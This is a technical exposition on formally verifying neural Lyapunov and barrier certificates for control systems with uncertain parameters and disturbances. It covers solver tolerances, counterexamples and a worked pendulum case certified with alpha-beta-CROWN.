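When f is known, a solver can prove the error bound directly, without samples or Lipschitz constants. Approximating a known f with a ReLU network is useful because the network is piecewise linear, a form that mixed-integer programs and tools for piecewise-linear systems require.

The running example can be put into this form by hand by replacing x^3 with straight segments between the multiples of 0.1. The largest error is 0.0064, on the segment from 0.8 to 0.9, while the error on the segment from 0 to 0.1 is at most 0.0004. With p between 0.8 and 1.2 and |d| ≤ 0.05, the earlier shell from 0.07 to 0.85 passes if the check uses each segment's own error. If it uses 0.0064 for every segment, it fails at the inner edge, where the model's inward push is 0.0553 and the disturbance and error together reach 0.0564.

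Abate and colleagues automate the construction with the same loop of training and counterexamples that produces neural certificates. They train a ReLU network on velocities computed from the known f, and dReal searches the region for a state where the network's error exceeds the chosen bound. The method works even where f has no Lipschitz constant, as for a water tank whose outflow depends on the square root of the water level. The square root has infinite slope at zero, so the sampling formula gives no bound there.

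The learned model needs fewer pieces than a regular grid for the same error. For a jet engine model with two state variables, a triangular mesh of 32 pieces had an error bound of 0.33, while networks averaging 27 pieces reached 0.077. The mesh bound comes from a general formula and may overstate the mesh's true error. Training sometimes fails. On a system with nested exponential and sine terms, half of the runs with the smallest network failed to certify even an error of 0.5 within five minutes. The dReal step takes most of the time and limits the method to small networks and few variables.

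Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, remove that bottleneck by never giving the solver the nonlinear equations. They divide the region into boxes and, on each box, replace f by its tangent at the centre plus an interval that contains the remainder. For x^3 on the box from 0.8 to 0.9, the tangent at 0.85 is too low by between 0 and 0.0065. The verifier Marabou then only has to check whether a neural network stays close to a linear function, which it can do directly. If the remainder is too wide, or if Marabou reports a violation at a point where the true error is within the bound, the program splits the box. Halving a box reduces the remainder to about a quarter.

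| System | Variables | Hidden neurons | Tangents and boxes | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Water tank | 1 | 3 layers of 64 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 10 and 16 | 4.4 s | 27 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 3 layers of 64 | 19 s | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 0.18 s | 39 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 3 layers of 64 | 69 s | over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 3 layers of 64 | 95 s | over 1 hour |

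With the larger network, dReal finished two of ten systems within the hour, while the new method certified all ten. The new method was 820 times faster on the water tank, and processing several boxes in parallel on an eight-core machine explains at most a factor of eight. A certificate benefits from the larger network's smaller error. The larger jet-engine network is certified to within 0.012 and the smaller one to within 0.039, and every reduction in the error bound e widens the shell in which a decrease can be proved. These bounds limit each component of the velocity separately, so the check has to treat w as a box.

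A low average error does not guarantee a small error everywhere, as an experiment by Mathiesen and colleagues shows. They took a network that predicts the next 50 states of a two-variable system from its starting state, and checked whether every predicted coordinate was within 0.1 of the truth. The network's mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.045 but would by itself allow a fifth of all predictions to be off by 0.1. The verification certified 99.03% of the region and found genuine violations in the rest. The program listed 29 counterexamples, one for each predicted coordinate that was off, but they came from only two starting states, both near a corner of the region, where training data tends to be sparse.

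A partly certified region can still support a certificate, because the transfer argument requires the error bound only on the sublevel set (or on the shell, if the inner set is known to be invariant). The argument holds if that set does not intersect any uncertified box. The 99.03% figure is a share of area and does not give the probability that a trajectory stays safe, since many trajectories may pass through the same small uncertified part of the region.

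The reference for the comparison can also be another network instead of an equation. In another experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on trajectories of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and compressed it to 67,000 parameters. They certified that the two networks differ by at most 0.6, which took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes. A certificate for the Lorenz system itself would also need a bound on the large network's error, which would be added to the bound between the networks.

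The box method also applies when f is unknown but can be measured and K_f is known. On each box, f then lies within K_f times the box's half-width of the value measured at the centre. Like the sampling formula, this requires densely spaced measurements, but the verifier bounds the network's actual variation over the box, so the error bound no longer depends on K_m. For the pendulum of Zhou and colleagues, K_m was 634 and K_f was 33, even though they prove that some network approximates the system with a Lipschitz constant barely above the system's own. If the trained network's true Lipschitz constant was no larger than the pendulum's, a sampling distance ten times as long would have given the same error bound, reducing the number of samples by a factor of a thousand, to about 4 trillion.

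### Bounds that hold with some probability

Bounding the model's error between finitely many sampled states requires an assumption about f, such as a Lipschitz constant. Statistical methods make other assumptions, and their bounds hold only with a stated probability.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Conditioned on the data, it has a mean μ(x), which serves as the model, and a standard deviation s(x), which is small near the samples and grows away from them. The error bound is |f(x) - μ(x)| ≤ b s(x) for some factor b, so the robust condition is ∇V · μ + b s |∇V| < 0. Zhou and colleagues mention two papers in which Berkenkamp and co-workers learn unknown systems this way, with stability guarantees that hold with high probability.

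The meaning of the probability depends on how b was chosen. In the simplest reading, f itself is random, and with b = 2 the true value at any one state lies in the band with probability of about 95%. But a certificate requires the band to hold at all states at once. If the errors at a hundred distant states were independent, the probability that all hundred lie in their bands would be only 0.6%.

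The theorems that suit certificates treat f as fixed and the measurement noise as random. They assume a limit on how irregular f can be, in a norm that depends on the type of Gaussian process, and give a larger b such that the band contains f everywhere with probability 95%, say. This means that if the data collection were repeated many times, the noise would make the bound false somewhere in up to 5% of the repetitions. In the others, the certificate holds for every trajectory and for all time, so the risk does not grow with hours of operation, but it does grow with repeated attempts. An engineer who collects fresh data ten times, each with a 5% risk, has up to a 40% chance that at least one of the ten bounds is false, and a bad certificate may pass because of that false bound.

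If the measurements are exact, the same smoothness assumption gives a deterministic bound. A known equilibrium at the origin counts as an exact measurement, so s(x) falls to zero there, roughly in proportion to the distance from it. The error bound therefore shrinks towards the target, as the previous argument required. Whether it shrinks fast enough depends on b, which depends on the assumed limit for f. Data cannot confirm either that limit or K_f.

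Random sampling gives a guarantee that needs no assumption about f. Let a be the largest error found at N independently drawn states. If the error exceeded a on more than a fraction q of the region, the chance that every sample missed that part would be at most (1 - q)^N. With N = 10,000 and q = 0.00138, that chance is about one in a million, so the error is almost certainly at most a on at least 99.86% of the region.

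In this guarantee, the one in a million refers to the draw of the samples, and the 99.86% refers to states drawn in the same way as those samples. Neither is the probability that the system is safe, because the closed loop's dynamics determine which states it visits. On |x| ≤ 0.9, the remaining 0.14% is an interval of width 0.0025. If that interval lies at x = 0.5 and the true velocity there points outwards, every trajectory that starts between 0.5 and 0.85 gets stuck at x = 0.5, although the model predicts convergence to zero.

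Such a reversal within 0.0025 requires a very steep slope, so a Lipschitz constant rules it out. Every state lies within 0.0025 of one whose error is at most a, so for the fitted example the error anywhere is at most 0.0063 + 2.81 · 0.0025 = 0.0133, with the same one-in-a-million risk. This is the sampling formula again, and it needs just as many samples in higher dimensions. Matching r = 0.0001 for the unicycle would take more than 60 trillion random samples.

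### Known terms with unknown coefficients

An engineer who knows which terms the equations contain needs far less data. Hu and colleagues assume that f(x, u) = A Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and the matrix A is unknown. The list can include extra functions, since their coefficients come out as zero. For the chaotic system mentioned above, Z has six entries and A has 18 coefficients. With exact measurements, solving a linear system recovers A exactly, so the model error is zero. Hu and colleagues used 300 samples for this example and 50 for a magnetically levitated ball.

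With noisy measurements, many matrices fit the data. Hu and colleagues assume a limit on the total noise over all samples and require V to decrease for every matrix consistent with the data under that limit. Their condition adds two terms to V' on the fitted model. One grows with the noise limit and the gradient of V, and the other grows with the size of Z at the current state. A positive number α, trained together with the networks, balances the two. With the best α at each state, the terms reduce to the length of the gradient times an error bound that depends on x.

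In the running example, let Z consist of x and x^3, and let each measured velocity be wrong by up to 0.05. For many samples spread evenly over |x| ≤ 0.9, the error bound works out as

0.05 √(23.1x^2 - 80.0x^4 + 82.3x^6).

The error bound is 0.072 at x = 0.5, 0.158 at x = 0.9, and about 0.24|x| near the origin. If the fit returns the true coefficients, the inward push |x| - |x|^3 exceeds this bound for 0 < |x| ≤ 0.9, so the certificate proves convergence to the origin. A constant error bound of 0.05 would have left convergence unproved within about 0.05 of the origin. The bound here shrinks to zero at the origin because every candidate model built from the listed terms is at rest there.

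The bound does not shrink as samples accumulate, because the condition allows for the worst possible combination of noise across all of them. It also covers only noise in the data. Hu and colleagues prove stability for a closed loop that runs without disturbance, so gusts or changing friction during operation would need a separate term. The list of functions is an assumption of the same kind as K_f. If the real system has a friction term that the list leaves out, no matrix in the fitted set describes that system, and the solver can accept a certificate that holds for every system in the set but may fail for the real one.

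## How uncertainty changes the solver's work and its answers

Uncertainty makes the check harder in two ways. Each unknown left in the formula adds a variable for the solver to search, which multiplies the number of boxes. The worst case also satisfies the inequality by a smaller margin than the nominal system does, so the solver must split the boxes more finely before it can decide them, and false violations become more likely.

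### More variables

With two state variables, three uncertain quantities and every axis divided into 20 cells, the nominal check has 20^2 = 400 cells and the robust check has 20^5 = 3.2 million. If a corner check is exact, only the eight corners of the uncertain quantities' range need checking, so 8 · 400 = 3,200 cells are enough. In alpha-beta-CROWN, the eight corners become eight conditions that must all hold. Li and colleagues explain that the program handles such conditions separately, so it can use fine cells for one difficult corner and coarse cells for the others.

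Branch and bound needs far fewer boxes than a full grid because it keeps regions with a comfortable margin in large pieces. It can also leave an unknown unsplit if the bound already uses that unknown's worst value. In the running system, with p and d kept as variables, halving x where necessary proves the shell from 0.07 to 0.85 with 17 boxes, each spanning the full ranges of p and d. A grid of equal cells would need 102 cells along x, or 40,800 in total with 20 cells each for p and d.

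The saving depends on which edge the solver splits. The simplest rule halves the longest one. In the running example, the edges have lengths 0.78 for x, 0.4 for p and 0.1 for d, so this rule halves x once, to 0.39, and then halves p. Splitting p gains nothing, because the half from 0.8 to 1.0 has the same worst case as the whole range and the other half only adds a box to check. The rule also compares lengths in different units. If the engineer enters an unknown mass in grams instead of kilograms, its edge becomes a thousand times longer and the solver splits it first.

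A second rule in alpha-beta-CROWN multiplies each edge by the slope of the linear bound in that direction and splits the edge with the largest product. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule, though they note that it does not always help. A large product means that the variable strongly influences the condition, but not necessarily that it makes the bound loose. Near x = 0.85, moving p across its range changes V' by 0.29, yet halving that range does not change the worst case.

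*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that Mathiesen and colleagues had used to certify learned models, which splits the edge of a box that contributes most to the error of the tangent approximation. Vertovec and colleagues argue that splitting boxes this way is less effective for barrier conditions because the condition couples several variables. They instead divide the region into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and halve the longest edge, which need not be parallel to an axis.

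Treating unknowns as extra variables enlarges the matrices in a sum-of-squares program. A polynomial of degree 6 is written as a sum of squares of polynomials of degree at most 3, so the matrix has one row for each monomial up to degree 3. With four variables, that is 35 rows. Adding three unknowns raises it to 120 rows and increases the number of independent matrix entries from 630 to 7,260. Checking the eight corners of the unknowns' ranges separately keeps the matrix at 35 rows but requires eight matrices.

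The margin the program needs also grows with the size of the matrix. Rounding leaves a small mismatch between the polynomial and the computed sum of squares. If no coefficient of the mismatch exceeds r in magnitude and the matrix has N rows, a smallest eigenvalue of at least N · r is enough to absorb the mismatch. By this test, a matrix with 120 rows needs more than three times the margin of one with 35 for the same r.

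### Less margin

The effect of margin is clearest with plain interval bounds, where a smaller margin requires narrower cells. At |x| = 0.85, the outer edge of the shell, V' is -0.2005 for the nominal system but only -0.0135 in the robust worst case. On a cell from a to 0.85, the interval upper bound on the nominal V' is -a^2 + 0.85^4, which is negative if a exceeds 0.7225, so the nominal check passes on cells up to 0.1275 wide. The robust bound is -0.8a^2 + 0.85^4 + 0.05 · 0.85, which is negative only if a exceeds 0.840, so the cell must be narrower than about 0.01. Splitting p or d does not help, because one of the pieces always contains p = 0.8 and d = 0.05.

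| | p = 1, d = 0 | All p and d |
|---|---|---|
| Widest cell ending at 0.85, intervals | 0.1275 | 0.010 |
| Widest cell ending at 0.85, linear bounds | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Equal cells for the shell, intervals | 7 | 102 |
| Cells after repeated halving, intervals | 6 | 17 |

The linear bounds in the table use a tangent for x^2 and a chord for x^4, with p and d at their worst values. Their error shrinks with the square of the cell's width, while that of plain intervals shrinks only in proportion to the width. If the margin falls by a factor of 100, cells must be about 100 times narrower with plain intervals but only about 10 times narrower with linear bounds.

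Some of the difficulty comes from the way the formula is written. For positive x, the condition V' < 0 is equivalent to

p - x^2 - d/x > 0,

which we get by dividing by -x^2. On a cell from a to 0.85, intervals bound the left side from below by 0.8 - 0.7225 - 0.05/a, which is positive for every a above 0.645. Three cells, with boundaries at 0.14 and 0.65, now prove the whole shell. The original form contains x three times and intervals treat the three as unrelated, so the large terms x^2 and x^4 no longer cancel. Dividing removes most of that loss. It takes a minute by hand and is well worth trying before buying a faster machine, although a neural certificate seldom offers such a simplification.

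Wei and colleagues derive the number of boxes that branch and bound needs in the worst case to find the minimum of a function of n variables to within δ. If the solver knows only a Lipschitz constant K, the number grows as (K/δ)^n. If it also knows a bound H on the second derivatives, the number grows as (H/δ)^(n/2). For a two-layer network of the kind they train, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, four inputs that range over a unit cube and δ = 0.001, their formulas give 16 trillion boxes without the second-derivative bound and 76 million with it. With seven inputs, the solver needs about 440 trillion boxes even with that bound. These numbers apply only if the solver has to split every box down to the smallest size. A solver that needs only the sign of the condition can stop once the error of its bound falls below the margin. A small margin therefore increases the number of boxes in the same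 way as a small δ, but only in the parts of the region where the margin is small.

### Published running times

The experiments of Vertovec and colleagues show this unevenness. Their systems have no disturbance, but the certificate still has a small margin in some places. Most of the refinement went to regions where the barrier or its invariance condition was close to zero, and the mesh stayed coarse elsewhere. Their six benchmarks took between 1,432 and about 3 million regions. Four of the six, including the ones with the fewest and the most regions, used networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took only 9,142 regions, but each needed around 15 times as much computing time as a region in most of the other runs. The difficulty of the system and the margin seem to determine the number of regions, while the network determines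 the computing time per region.

dReal could be compared with the new method on four benchmarks. Given the same trained networks, it verified two of them, in 11 and 30 minutes, and timed out on the other two. The new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on the two that dReal verified.

Wei and colleagues include a disturbance but replace it with its worst case, so it adds no variables. Their bound on the slope of the decrease condition contains one term proportional to the speed of the state and, for a constant disturbance limit, a matching term proportional to that limit. In their quadrotor model, the wind is limited to 0.003 while the state can reach a speed of at least 1.7, so the wind raises the slope bound by less than 0.2%. The wind's main effect is to reduce the margin by which the decrease condition holds.

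How much time the disturbance adds is unknown, because the paper reports no times for the same certificates without it. The paper does report times for checking the positivity condition, V > 0, which involves neither the disturbance nor the dynamics. On a graphics processor, checking positivity took 0.8 seconds for the quadrotor and 9 seconds for a robot arm with eight state variables. Checking the decrease condition took 8.4 minutes and 9.5 hours, respectively. Much of the difference must come from the dynamics, the controller and the gradient of V, which appear only in the decrease condition.

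Tighter bounds saved far more time than faster hardware. For a pole balanced on a cart, with four state variables, the decrease check on a graphics card took 13 seconds with second and third derivatives but had not finished after four hours with the Lipschitz constant alone. The faster method took 89 seconds on an ordinary processor. With two state variables, the Lipschitz bound was slightly faster because the check needed so few boxes that computing the extra derivatives took more time than it saved.

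### Tolerance against margin

A delta-complete solver may report a false violation wherever the margin is smaller than δ. In the running system, the exact condition holds for |x| between 0.063 and 0.861. With δ = 0.01, the solver may report a violation at any |x| up to about 0.15, because V' there is above -0.01 for the worst p and d. This limit falls to 0.079 with δ = 0.001 and to 0.065 with δ = 0.0001. The smallest margin in the shell is 0.0004, at |x| = 0.07, so only a δ below 0.0004 guarantees the answer "unsat".

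The way the engineer enters the limits on the unknowns can also change the solver's answer. The theory of Gao, Avigad and Clarke keeps each variable's range exact and loosens only the inequalities in the formula. If p ≥ 0.8 and |d| ≤ 0.05 appear as inequalities, δ = 0.01 turns them into p ≥ 0.79 and |d| ≤ 0.06. The solver may then report false violations out to 0.16, and also beyond 0.839 near the outer edge, in a shell it would otherwise have passed. Declaring p and d as variables with their original ranges avoids the problem.

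δ is an absolute number, so its effect depends on the scale of V. Dividing V by 10 doesn't change what it proves about the system, but it divides V' by 10. A solver with δ = 0.001 then allows the same false violations as one with δ = 0.01 did before.

*Numerically-Robust Inductive Proof Rules for Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Gao, Kapinski and colleagues, 2019) builds the margin into the proof rule. It replaces strict inequalities, which a certificate can satisfy by an arbitrarily small amount, with inequalities that require a fixed positive gap. For stability, it also makes no claim about behavior within a small distance ε of the target. The guarantee is slightly weaker, but a numerical solver can prove it. In the running system, one could require V' ≤ -0.001 for |x| between 0.1 and 0.85. The largest V' there is -0.0029, which leaves a margin of 0.0019, so any solver with a δ smaller than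 that has to accept the certificate. The drawback is that the inner set extends to 0.1 instead of 0.07.

A tolerance can also lead a solver to accept an invalid certificate. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues reports success if its lower bound on the minimum of the function being checked is non-negative, or if its upper and lower bounds are within δ of each other and the upper bound is non-negative. The second rule proves only that the function is at least -δ. They set δ to 10^-6 throughout, but for the cart, the quadrotor and the robot arm, the decrease they require at the edge of the excluded ball is only 10^-7 to 5 × 10^-7. A run that stopped by the second rule would therefore not rule out that V rises very slowly there. Subtracting δ from the function before the check, or requiring a decrease larger than δ, would fix this.

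### Real and spurious counterexamples

A reported violation needs more interpretation than an "unsat" or "verified" answer, which needs only the tests for contradictory assumptions. The engineer should first substitute the reported x, p and d into the original formula, with the original limits and without the tolerance, using exact fractions or interval arithmetic so that rounding errors don't change the result in a close case. If every limit holds and V' ≥ 0, the counterexample is real.

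If V' is negative, the reported triple is spurious, but a real violation may still exist at the same state. Suppose the engineer extends the shell to 0.87 and uses δ = 0.01. The solver may return x = 0.865, p = 0.81 and d = 0.045, where V' = -0.0073. With the same x but the worst values p = 0.8 and d = 0.05, V' is +0.0045. So before dismissing a report, the engineer should hold x fixed and maximise V' over the unknowns, which is easy if they enter linearly and takes a few steps of gradient ascent otherwise.

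If a state passes this second test, the counterexample is spurious, but the condition may still fail elsewhere in the region, so the certificate is neither proved nor disproved. In the extended shell, the solver could just as well have returned x = 0.1, where the condition holds for every p and d, without reporting the real violation near 0.87.

The usual next step is to lower δ below the margin at the reported state, here 0.0029. If that makes the solver too slow, the engineer can split the region by hand and use a small δ only on the pieces with little margin. For the running system, δ = 0.01 is small enough from 0.16 to 0.85, and only the short piece from 0.07 to 0.16 needs a δ below 0.0004.

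Some verifiers avoid spurious reports by testing separately for a proof and for a violation. Vertovec and colleagues compute upper and lower linear bounds on each simplex. If the pessimistic bound satisfies the condition, the simplex is verified. If the optimistic bound violates it at some point, the exact condition fails there too, and the certificate is invalid. If neither test succeeds, the program splits the simplex. Alpha-beta-CROWN splits boxes and repeats its gradient search on each smaller box, where Li and colleagues note that violations may be easier to find. If the box includes p and d, the search varies them along with the state.

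"Unknown" and a timeout mean only that the solver ran out of its budget, and other solver failures are just as inconclusive. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, dReal ran out of memory on several decrease conditions, and alpha-beta-CROWN returned "not a number" on most of them. Wei and colleagues' own method verified the same certificates, so these failures were not evidence against the certificates. If the solver can list its unfinished boxes, their location can help explain why it didn't finish. In the running system, boxes left over near 0.07 or 0.85 suggest that the shell reaches too close to the limits of the condition, while boxes left over everywhere suggest loose bounds or too little time.

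### Repairs after a real counterexample

A real counterexample disproves the condition, but the closed loop may still behave as required. Simulating the system from the reported state, with p and d held at the reported values, is a quick way to find out more. From x = 0.9 with p = 0.8 and d = 0.05, the state moves outwards at a speed of 0.059 and keeps accelerating. No other V could certify that state, so retraining would not help.

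The engineer then has to shrink the region or the uncertainty set. If the violation occurs at a state x* outside the inner set, it rules out every outer level at or above V(x*), so the next attempt should use a c2 below V(x*). If x* lies near the target, raising the inner level c1 may be enough. Shrinking the uncertainty set is legitimate only if there is reason to believe the real system stays within the smaller set, such as a more accurate measurement of the payload or a rule against flying in strong wind.

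If the simulated trajectory converges, V may be at fault. Retraining is appropriate in this case, and the training data should include the reported p and d along with the state, since the same state may satisfy the condition at nominal values. Wei and colleagues put the worst-case disturbance term into the training loss, so that every sampled state is evaluated under its worst disturbance. For uncertain parameters, they suggest searching for bad values during training. They also train towards a positive margin at the samples, which starts large and gradually shrinks, because a network that only just satisfies the inequality at the samples will probably violate it between them.

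Serry and colleagues train their network on all possible next states together. If the disturbance set is a box and each disturbance acts on a different state variable, the next states also form a box, and the network takes that box's centre and half-widths as inputs. The training targets come from finitely many random disturbance sequences, which can miss the worst one, so a solver must still check the trained function.

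Retraining may also never end. The two-matrix example has no common V, so each new network would produce a new real counterexample, even though every simulation with s held fixed looks stable. If violations keep moving during training, the condition may be impossible to satisfy. For a constant or slowly varying parameter, a V that depends on the parameter is worth trying.

### The largest tolerated disturbance

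A check for one disturbance bound gives a yes or no, but an engineer often wants to know how large the bound could be. If the condition holds for all |d| ≤ D, it also holds for every smaller bound, so bisection can locate the limit. In the running system, with the shell from 0.07 to 0.85 and p between 0.8 and 1.2, the condition holds at D = 0 and fails at D = 0.1. Bisection then gives a pass at 0.05, fails at 0.075, 0.0625 and 0.05625, and passes at 0.0531, 0.0547 and 0.0555. After these seven checks, the limit lies between 0.0555 and 0.05625.

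The exact limit is 0.0557, the smallest inward push 0.8|x| - |x|^3 in the shell, which occurs at the inner edge. The push at the outer edge is 0.0659, so accepting a larger inner set raises the tolerance by about 18%.

A tolerance δ in the solver leaves a gap between the values of D that pass and those that fail. The largest D that gives "unsat" is a proven lower limit on what the certificate tolerates, and the smallest D with a real counterexample is an upper limit. A spurious counterexample must not count as a failure. For a shell that begins at 0.07, δ = 0.001 guarantees "unsat" only for D below 0.0414, while δ = 0.0001 guarantees it up to 0.0542. The gap is δ divided by |x|, so it is widest near the target.

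The last few checks also take the most computation, because bisection keeps testing values of D that leave almost no margin. With plain intervals, the first cell at the inner edge can be 0.0077 wide for D = 0.05 but only 0.0008 wide for D = 0.055. Stopping is sensible as soon as the remaining gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the disturbance measurements.

If the disturbance enters linearly, one optimisation can replace the search. The largest tolerated D is the minimum, over all states in the shell, of the ratio of the rate at which V falls without disturbance to the dual norm of G^T ∇V. For the running system, this ratio is the inward push. The optimisation mode of alpha-beta-CROWN suits this task. Li and colleagues describe it as returning the best point found and using certified lower bounds to guide the search. The certificate provably tolerates a disturbance as large as the lower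 bound, but not one as large as the value at the best point.

When several quantities are uncertain, none has a single largest acceptable value, since a stronger wind may be acceptable if the payload is lighter. One can instead scale the whole uncertainty set around the nominal values by a common factor s. For the running system, this means p between 1 - 0.2s and 1 + 0.2s, and |d| ≤ 0.05s. The condition on the same shell holds for s up to 1.07. The outer edge now sets the limit, because lowering p reduces the margin more there. Since 1.07 is close to 1, the certificate would fail if the bound on either p or d were slightly too tight.

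### Networks with limited gradients

The solver's work depends on how steep and how curved V is, and the engineer can influence both before training. Wei and colleagues use layers that guarantee the network's output changes by at most a chosen constant γ times the change in its input. From γ and the weights, they compute bounds on the second and third derivatives. If the layers are all of the same kind, the bound on the second derivatives grows linearly with the number of layers. The corresponding bound for ordinary networks grew much faster in their tests.

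Limiting the gradient does not in principle exclude any Lyapunov function on a bounded region, because multiplying V by a small positive number reduces its slope and keeps the proof valid. A network of a given size still loses some flexibility, which Wei and colleagues accept in exchange for faster verification. The choice of layer made little difference for the cart and pole, where three constructions certified between 5.30% and 5.40% of the state space.

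Raising γ slowed the check, but by much less than the worst-case formula suggests. In eight dimensions, doubling the Lipschitz constant multiplies the worst-case number of boxes by 256 if the solver uses that constant alone. For the eight-variable robot arm, doubling γ from 0.5 to 1 increased the time to check the decrease condition from 5.1 to 9.5 hours. For the cart and pole, raising γ from 1 to 4 increased it from 11 to 18 seconds.

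Wei and colleagues advise against lowering γ as far as possible. With δ fixed, a flatter V shrinks both the margin and the error of the bounds, so the solver finishes sooner only because its check is less precise in relative terms. A very flat V also has tiny gradients, which make the network harder to train. The controller needs its own limit, high enough for it to do its job. Wei and colleagues set this limit at or slightly above the gain of a standard linear design. For the cart and pole, they used limits of 84 for the controller and 1 for V.

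## A published check from start to finish: a pendulum with uncertain torque

In April 2026, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak applied most of the steps described so far to a pendulum. A motor at the pivot has to balance it upright, although the torque that reaches the pendulum may differ from the torque commanded. They trained a neural controller and a neural certificate together and used alpha-beta-CROWN to find the starting states from which the controller provably works.

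### The pendulum and its controller

The pendulum has a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m. Let θ be its angle from upright, u the motor torque and d a disturbance torque, both in newton metres. With the published parameters, the equation of motion is

θ'' = 19.62 sin θ - 2.67 θ' + 26.7 (u + d).

The motor delivers at most 0.75 Nm in either direction. Gravity exerts the most torque, 0.736 Nm, when the pendulum is horizontal, so the motor can just hold it there. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) used a pendulum of the same mass and length, with a slightly weaker motor but five times the friction.

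The controller is a small recurrent network that reads the angle and speed. It has eight ReLU neurons and carries two numbers from one time step to the next as memory. The closed loop therefore has four state variables, two for the pendulum and two for the memory. Euler's method with a time step of 0.01 s turns the equations into a one-step map that adds 0.01 times the current rate of change to the state.

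Training starts from a controller designed with matrix inequalities. This initial design also supplies a quadratic certificate V. It ignores the torque limit, but the later checks include it. The design method resembles the one in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024), which trains neural controllers with guaranteed stability margins for linear systems connected to uncertain or nonlinear parts.

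### A disturbance with a bounded effect

In the first experiment, d can take any value up to 0.075 Nm at each step. Let e be the vector of angle and speed. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak require

V(next state) - V(x) ≤ γ^2 d^2 - |e|^2.

This is a dissipation inequality. V acts as a store of energy, which is why they call it a storage function, and the right-hand side, the supply rate, limits how much the store can gain in one step. (They also multiply the supply rate by a positive factor, tuned in training, which does not affect γ.) Adding the inequality over many steps cancels every value of V except the first and last. Since V is never negative,

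sum of |e|^2 ≤ γ^2 · (sum of d^2) + V(starting state).

The l2 norm of a signal is the square root of its sum of squares. The l2 norm of e is therefore at most γ times that of d, apart from the contribution of the starting state, so γ bounds the l2-gain.

The same calculation applies to the running system in continuous time. For |x| ≤ 0.6, V = 2.27x^2 gives V' ≤ -2x^2 + 4.55|x||d|. This bound is at most 5.17d^2 - x^2, because subtracting it from 5.17d^2 - x^2 leaves (2.27|d| - |x|)^2, which is never negative. The gain is therefore at most 2.27, the same factor as in the input-to-state estimate on that interval.

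For the pendulum, γ is 100, which is a weak requirement. If the disturbance stays at 0.075 Nm, the bound allows e to have a root-mean-square size of 7.5, with angle in radians and speed in radians per second. V may even rise wherever |e| is below 7.5, which could include every state in the certified set. The dissipation inequality therefore doesn't guarantee that the state stays in that set, so the separate condition V(next state) ≤ ρ is essential. Once the verifier proves that condition, the state never leaves the set, and the dissipation inequality can be summed over any number of steps. The gain bound is more informative for disturbances that fade. If the sum of d^2 is finite, so is the sum of |e|^2, and the pendulum must settle upright.

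### An unknown change in the torque

The second experiment has no d. Instead, the pendulum receives the torque v + w, where v is the controller's output after clipping to the motor's limit and w = Δ(v) is an error. Δ is an unknown operator, meaning any rule that turns the signal v into the signal w. The only assumption is that w never exceeds 25% of v in size, which can be written as a quadratic constraint:

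0.0625 v^2 - w^2 ≥ 0.

Matrix-inequality methods use this form because they can add the constraint to the certificate condition with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, as in the S-procedure. The supply rate is now zero, so V has to decrease, and the condition becomes

V(next state) - V(x) + λ (0.0625 v^2 - w^2) ≤ 0.

The verifier needs a box, however, and the limit on w depends on the state through v. We therefore write w = 0.25 s v, where s has fixed bounds of -1 and 1. This gives exactly the allowed values of w. The query now has five variables, the four states and s.

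The pendulum receives (1 + 0.25s)v, which is between 75% and 125% of the commanded torque. Since s may change at every step, the proof covers a motor whose strength is wrong by a constant factor, one that weakens as it heats up, and one whose torque is a nonlinear function of the command within these limits. Checking s = -1 and s = 1 would be enough for the initial quadratic V, which is convex, but a neural V requires checking the whole interval.

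Some common motor faults violate the 25% limit. A motor that does not respond to very small commands has w = -v for those commands, an error of 100%. A motor that responds late also violates the limit. When the command changes sign, v passes through zero, so w must be zero at that instant, but the late motor is still delivering its earlier torque. Integral quadratic constraints, which limit the error accumulated over time, can describe such delays, but Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak leave them to future work.

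### Training and the search for a level

During training, the program draws random combinations of state and disturbance (or s) from a box and penalises every violation. Random points easily miss a thin region of violations, so the program also runs a gradient search for the worst points. It stores them in a ranked buffer and reuses them later in training.

With these penalties alone, training could remove violations by shrinking the sublevel set. To counteract this, the program also selects 1,024 states in a band around the edge of the initial certified region and penalises any with V above the level ρ, which lie outside the current sublevel set.

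After several rounds in which the gradient search finds no violation, the program tries to enlarge the box. It simulates the closed loop from states outside the current box, keeps the trajectories that reach the upright position, and expands the box to contain them, up to a maximum growth factor. Training ends when the box stops growing. These simulations only suggest where the controller may work, and the proof comes afterwards.

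For the proof, the program keeps the controller and V fixed and searches for a large ρ by bisection. It estimates the lowest value of V on the faces of the box and starts at about 95% of that value. At each level, the gradient search looks for a violation. If it finds none, alpha-beta-CROWN checks the invariance condition and then the dissipation inequality. The program moves to a lower level if either check fails and to a higher one if both pass.

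Every accepted level has its own proof, but the search can miss the largest valid level because a sublevel set can be invariant even when a smaller one is not. In the running system with |d| ≤ 0.05, the interval |x| ≤ 0.5 is invariant but |x| ≤ 0.05 is not. A bisection that rejected 0.05 and then searched only smaller values would never find the larger interval. For the pendulum, this can happen only in the gain experiment, because without d a decrease in V makes every level invariant.

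### Certified areas and running times

| | Area (rad · rad/s) | Training (min) | Verification (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain: matrix inequalities** | 0.16 | – | 0.03 |
| Gain: verifier, before training | 8.2 | – | 9 |
| Gain: V trained | 10.8 | 3 | 33 |
| Gain: controller and V trained | 12.5 | 6 | 26 |
| **Uncertain torque: matrix inequalities** | 0.80 | – | 0.03 |
| Uncertain torque: verifier, before training | 6.0 | – | 21 |
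| Uncertain torque: V trained | 7.1 | 7 | 99 |
| Uncertain torque: controller and V trained | 8.1 | 19 | 96 |

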